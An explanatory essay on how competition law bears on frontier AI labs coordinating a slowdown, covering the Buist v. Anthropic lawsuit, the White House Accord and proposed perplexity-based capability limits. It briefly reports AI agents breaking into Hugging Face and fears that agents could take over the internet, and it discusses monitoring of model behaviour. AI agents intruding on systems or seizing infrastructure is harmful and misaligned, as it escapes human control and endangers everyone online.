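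An agreement to limit the pace of development carries the most risk under competition law. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers should also stop work on similar models until adequate safeguards are in place. They described four ways to arrange this, and Felstead assessed the legal risk of each.

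| How the companies pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract to pause if any member's model fails a test | High, because a court may see a limit on output and condemn it per se |
| Each hires the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports any company's failure | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would support an argument for the rule of reason |
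| A law requires them to pause | None |

OpenAI's Charter pledges to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI and to start assisting it. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to accept the assistance, and the two companies would then have an agreement.

Felstead doubts that most genuine safety cooperation would break the law, but thinks legal uncertainty could be enough to discourage it. The risk also depends on which cases the authorities choose to bring. By November 2025 regulators had not challenged Stargate, a joint venture to build data centres, although a Yale expert believed it was illegal, according to Fortune's *AI rivals like OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle are collaborating to build Stargate* (2025). Companies that cooperate to build more can at least argue that customers will benefit. A slowdown would also work against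 the rapid competition that the White House has welcomed. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a senior economic official there, said it was "a blessing" that one lab's model overtook another's every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

### From an essay to a lawsuit

In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined how European competition law might apply to ideas such as sharing excess profits or helping a rival that was ahead. They found a potential conflict between the law and many forms of cooperation, and suggested ways to reduce it. At that time, no group of leading developers was publicly discussing a joint slowdown.

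That changed on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. An extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

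1. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, a step that Anthropic took at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard these would be to verify.

The second step is the one that could break antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledged that some of it would need government support. He asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis voiced support the day the essay appeared.

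Altman said two days later that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is a proposed class action on behalf of paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

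They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, his rivals' replies as acceptance and Lehane's statement as confirmation, and they describe the companies' agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that the companies' request for a waiver shows they knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. The alleged harm is that a subscription is worth less if the product improves more slowly than it would have under competition.

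The plaintiffs don't say the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if companies controlled its safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

### The weak points of the case

The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and they have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. An executive who praises a rival's essay has not promised to do what it proposes. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege more than similar behavior by competitors. Lehane's statement is the plaintiffs' best evidence, because several weeks of joint work suggest more than a shared opinion. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also planning a standards body, and a court would be more likely to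 judge work on that body under the rule of reason.

The plaintiffs will also have difficulty proving harm. They sued six days after the essay appeared, before a slowdown could have much affected what subscribers received, and the companies had not announced any joint limit on their pace. Even if a future model is late, the plaintiffs would have to show that the agreement caused the delay. Anthropic says it chose its six-week training delay alone, which would be legal. A court might view similar delays differently if several companies announced them after talking to one another, so the lawsuit gives companies a reason to avoid even appearing to coordinate.

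News reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling in the case. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation because the possible damages are large. Suppose an agreement made a $20-a-month subscription worth 5% less for a year, and the class included 30 million subscribers. Each would have lost $12, for a total of $360 million, and tripled damages would be almost $1.1 billion.

### Ways to make cooperation legal

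Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, as it did in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which allowed companies to exchange information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models, and Felstead supports it. The draft would protect companies that warn each other about a dangerous capability, but it doesn't clearly cover a promise to stop training. If Amodei's proposed waiver covers only conversations, companies would likewise still need permission for whatever they agreed to do. Felstead therefore also suggests amending the 1993 law to permit pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

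The antitrust authorities could act faster than Congress by publishing guidance. In 2000 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which included "safety zones" for arrangements they would presume to be lawful. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of up to 20%, so it would be of little use to the leading AI developers. The authorities withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026.

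The replies broadly supported cooperation on safety, but support for a limit on pace was much weaker. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours covering AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center, another free-market research group, asked for clear guidance on standards and safety testing. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2026) supported safe harbours for testing models, setting open standards and sharing reports of misuse. But it wanted exchanges of companies' future output and innovation plans to remain "highly suspect", and companies could hardly negotiate a pace limit without discussing those plans.

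Antitrust specialists seem to hold a similar view. In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust*, a set of experts' answers to a question about cooperation on AI safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber's panel includes former senior enforcers from seven administrations, according to its *The Prompt Report* (2025). Its members know how the authorities think, but the Chamber chose them, so their answers may not represent the whole profession. When the Chamber asked about cooperation guidelines more generally, several members wanted safe harbours back, and one said in the Chamber's *The Prompt* that "bright lines to cite" help when advising clients.

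A company with a specific plan can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department explains how it might respond. Neither a letter nor general guidance prevents customers from suing, so guidance would not have kept *Buist* out of court. A later administration can also reverse the department's position.

A government official who arranges talks between AI companies can't make an illegal agreement between them legal. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that informal approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it.

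A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid the problem, because companies wouldn't need a private agreement to follow it. It is also the only remedy that would reliably bind a company that didn't want to slow down. But such a law would be politically difficult to pass. Felstead points to gridlock in Congress, and President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy".

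### What the companies have agreed and proposed

On 29 September 2026, less than two weeks after the lawsuit, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia signed for their companies, as reported by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Each company agreed to four measures:

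- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a board committee that oversees the results.

The Accord has no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that the companies would have their safety teams and auditors in place by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

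None of the four measures limits speed, so Gan expects the race to continue even if Congress makes them compulsory. Audits could still improve safety work, but developers would respond by going faster. In Gan's model, if safety research became twice as productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 32% if developers kept to their original speed, but only to 44% once they sped up in response.

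Gan's model leaves out a way audits could help slow the race later. A limit on the pace of development needs inspectors who can see unreleased models, and companies that already admit auditors would find it easier to accept such inspectors. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so a rival may learn little from them. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

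In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from the end of November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors), and pacing the frontier. The first three resemble the Accord but would have legal force. The last two would restrict how fast a company could advance. For example, Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Because these would be laws, companies could comply without promising each other anything.

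On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. If the companies agreed to this among themselves, it would be the type of pausing agreement that Felstead considers legally riskiest.

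OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Because perplexity is a single figure, an inspector could compare it across companies.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without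 improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. His objections are to the measure, and a limit based on several tests might meet some of them, though it would give companies more details to disagree about.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

Critics suspect the leading companies want a slowdown to protect their position. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it, and says all of his proposals benefit Anthropic. For instance, Anthropic would gain if the government required its rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already had. Fixed costs are also a greater burden for small companies. An audit that cost $20 million a year would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% for a company with $100 million in revenue.

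The best answer to the objection that such rules protect incumbents is that some would hurt the leaders most. If one company is six months ahead of another and both have to wait 60 days after each new model, the leader keeps roughly the same lead. But if both have to stop at a certain level of capability until safeguards are ready, the leader stops first and the follower can catch up. Amodei's waiting period is therefore easier to criticize as protecting incumbents than OpenAI's proposed limits are, at least if the safeguards take a long time to develop. A law could also exempt small companies until they came close to the frontier.

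Karpf's larger objection is that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who earned a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn would eventually apply for a job there, while one paid the same as staff by Anthropic would not be independent. Karpf compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

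Amodei can reply that he also wants governments to require evaluators, and that without voluntary evaluation, companies would do nothing while waiting for a law that the president opposes. Governments also lack the staff, computing power and legal authority to test private models themselves, according to Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute. These are good reasons to start with voluntary evaluation, but they don't address Karpf's point about money. Companies could pay a fee to a public body that chose the evaluators and set their salaries, so that no evaluator depended on the company under review.

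A third group of critics warns that slowing American companies would help China. A treaty would remove the problem, but Chatham House considers it politically untenable for now. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees little reason to bind them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Chatham House thinks serious international rules may come only after a crisis.

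Supporters of pacing reply that a country with a lead can slow down somewhat and stay ahead. Goldstein and Salib put the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba about six months behind the American leaders. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days, or about four months, so the United States could adopt the rule alone and still be about two months ahead. Chinese companies that learn by copying American models would slow down too. But a longer slowdown, or a theft of the leading models, would eliminate that margin. Amodei therefore wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while the two governments negotiate. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which China can use without letting anyone inspect its models.
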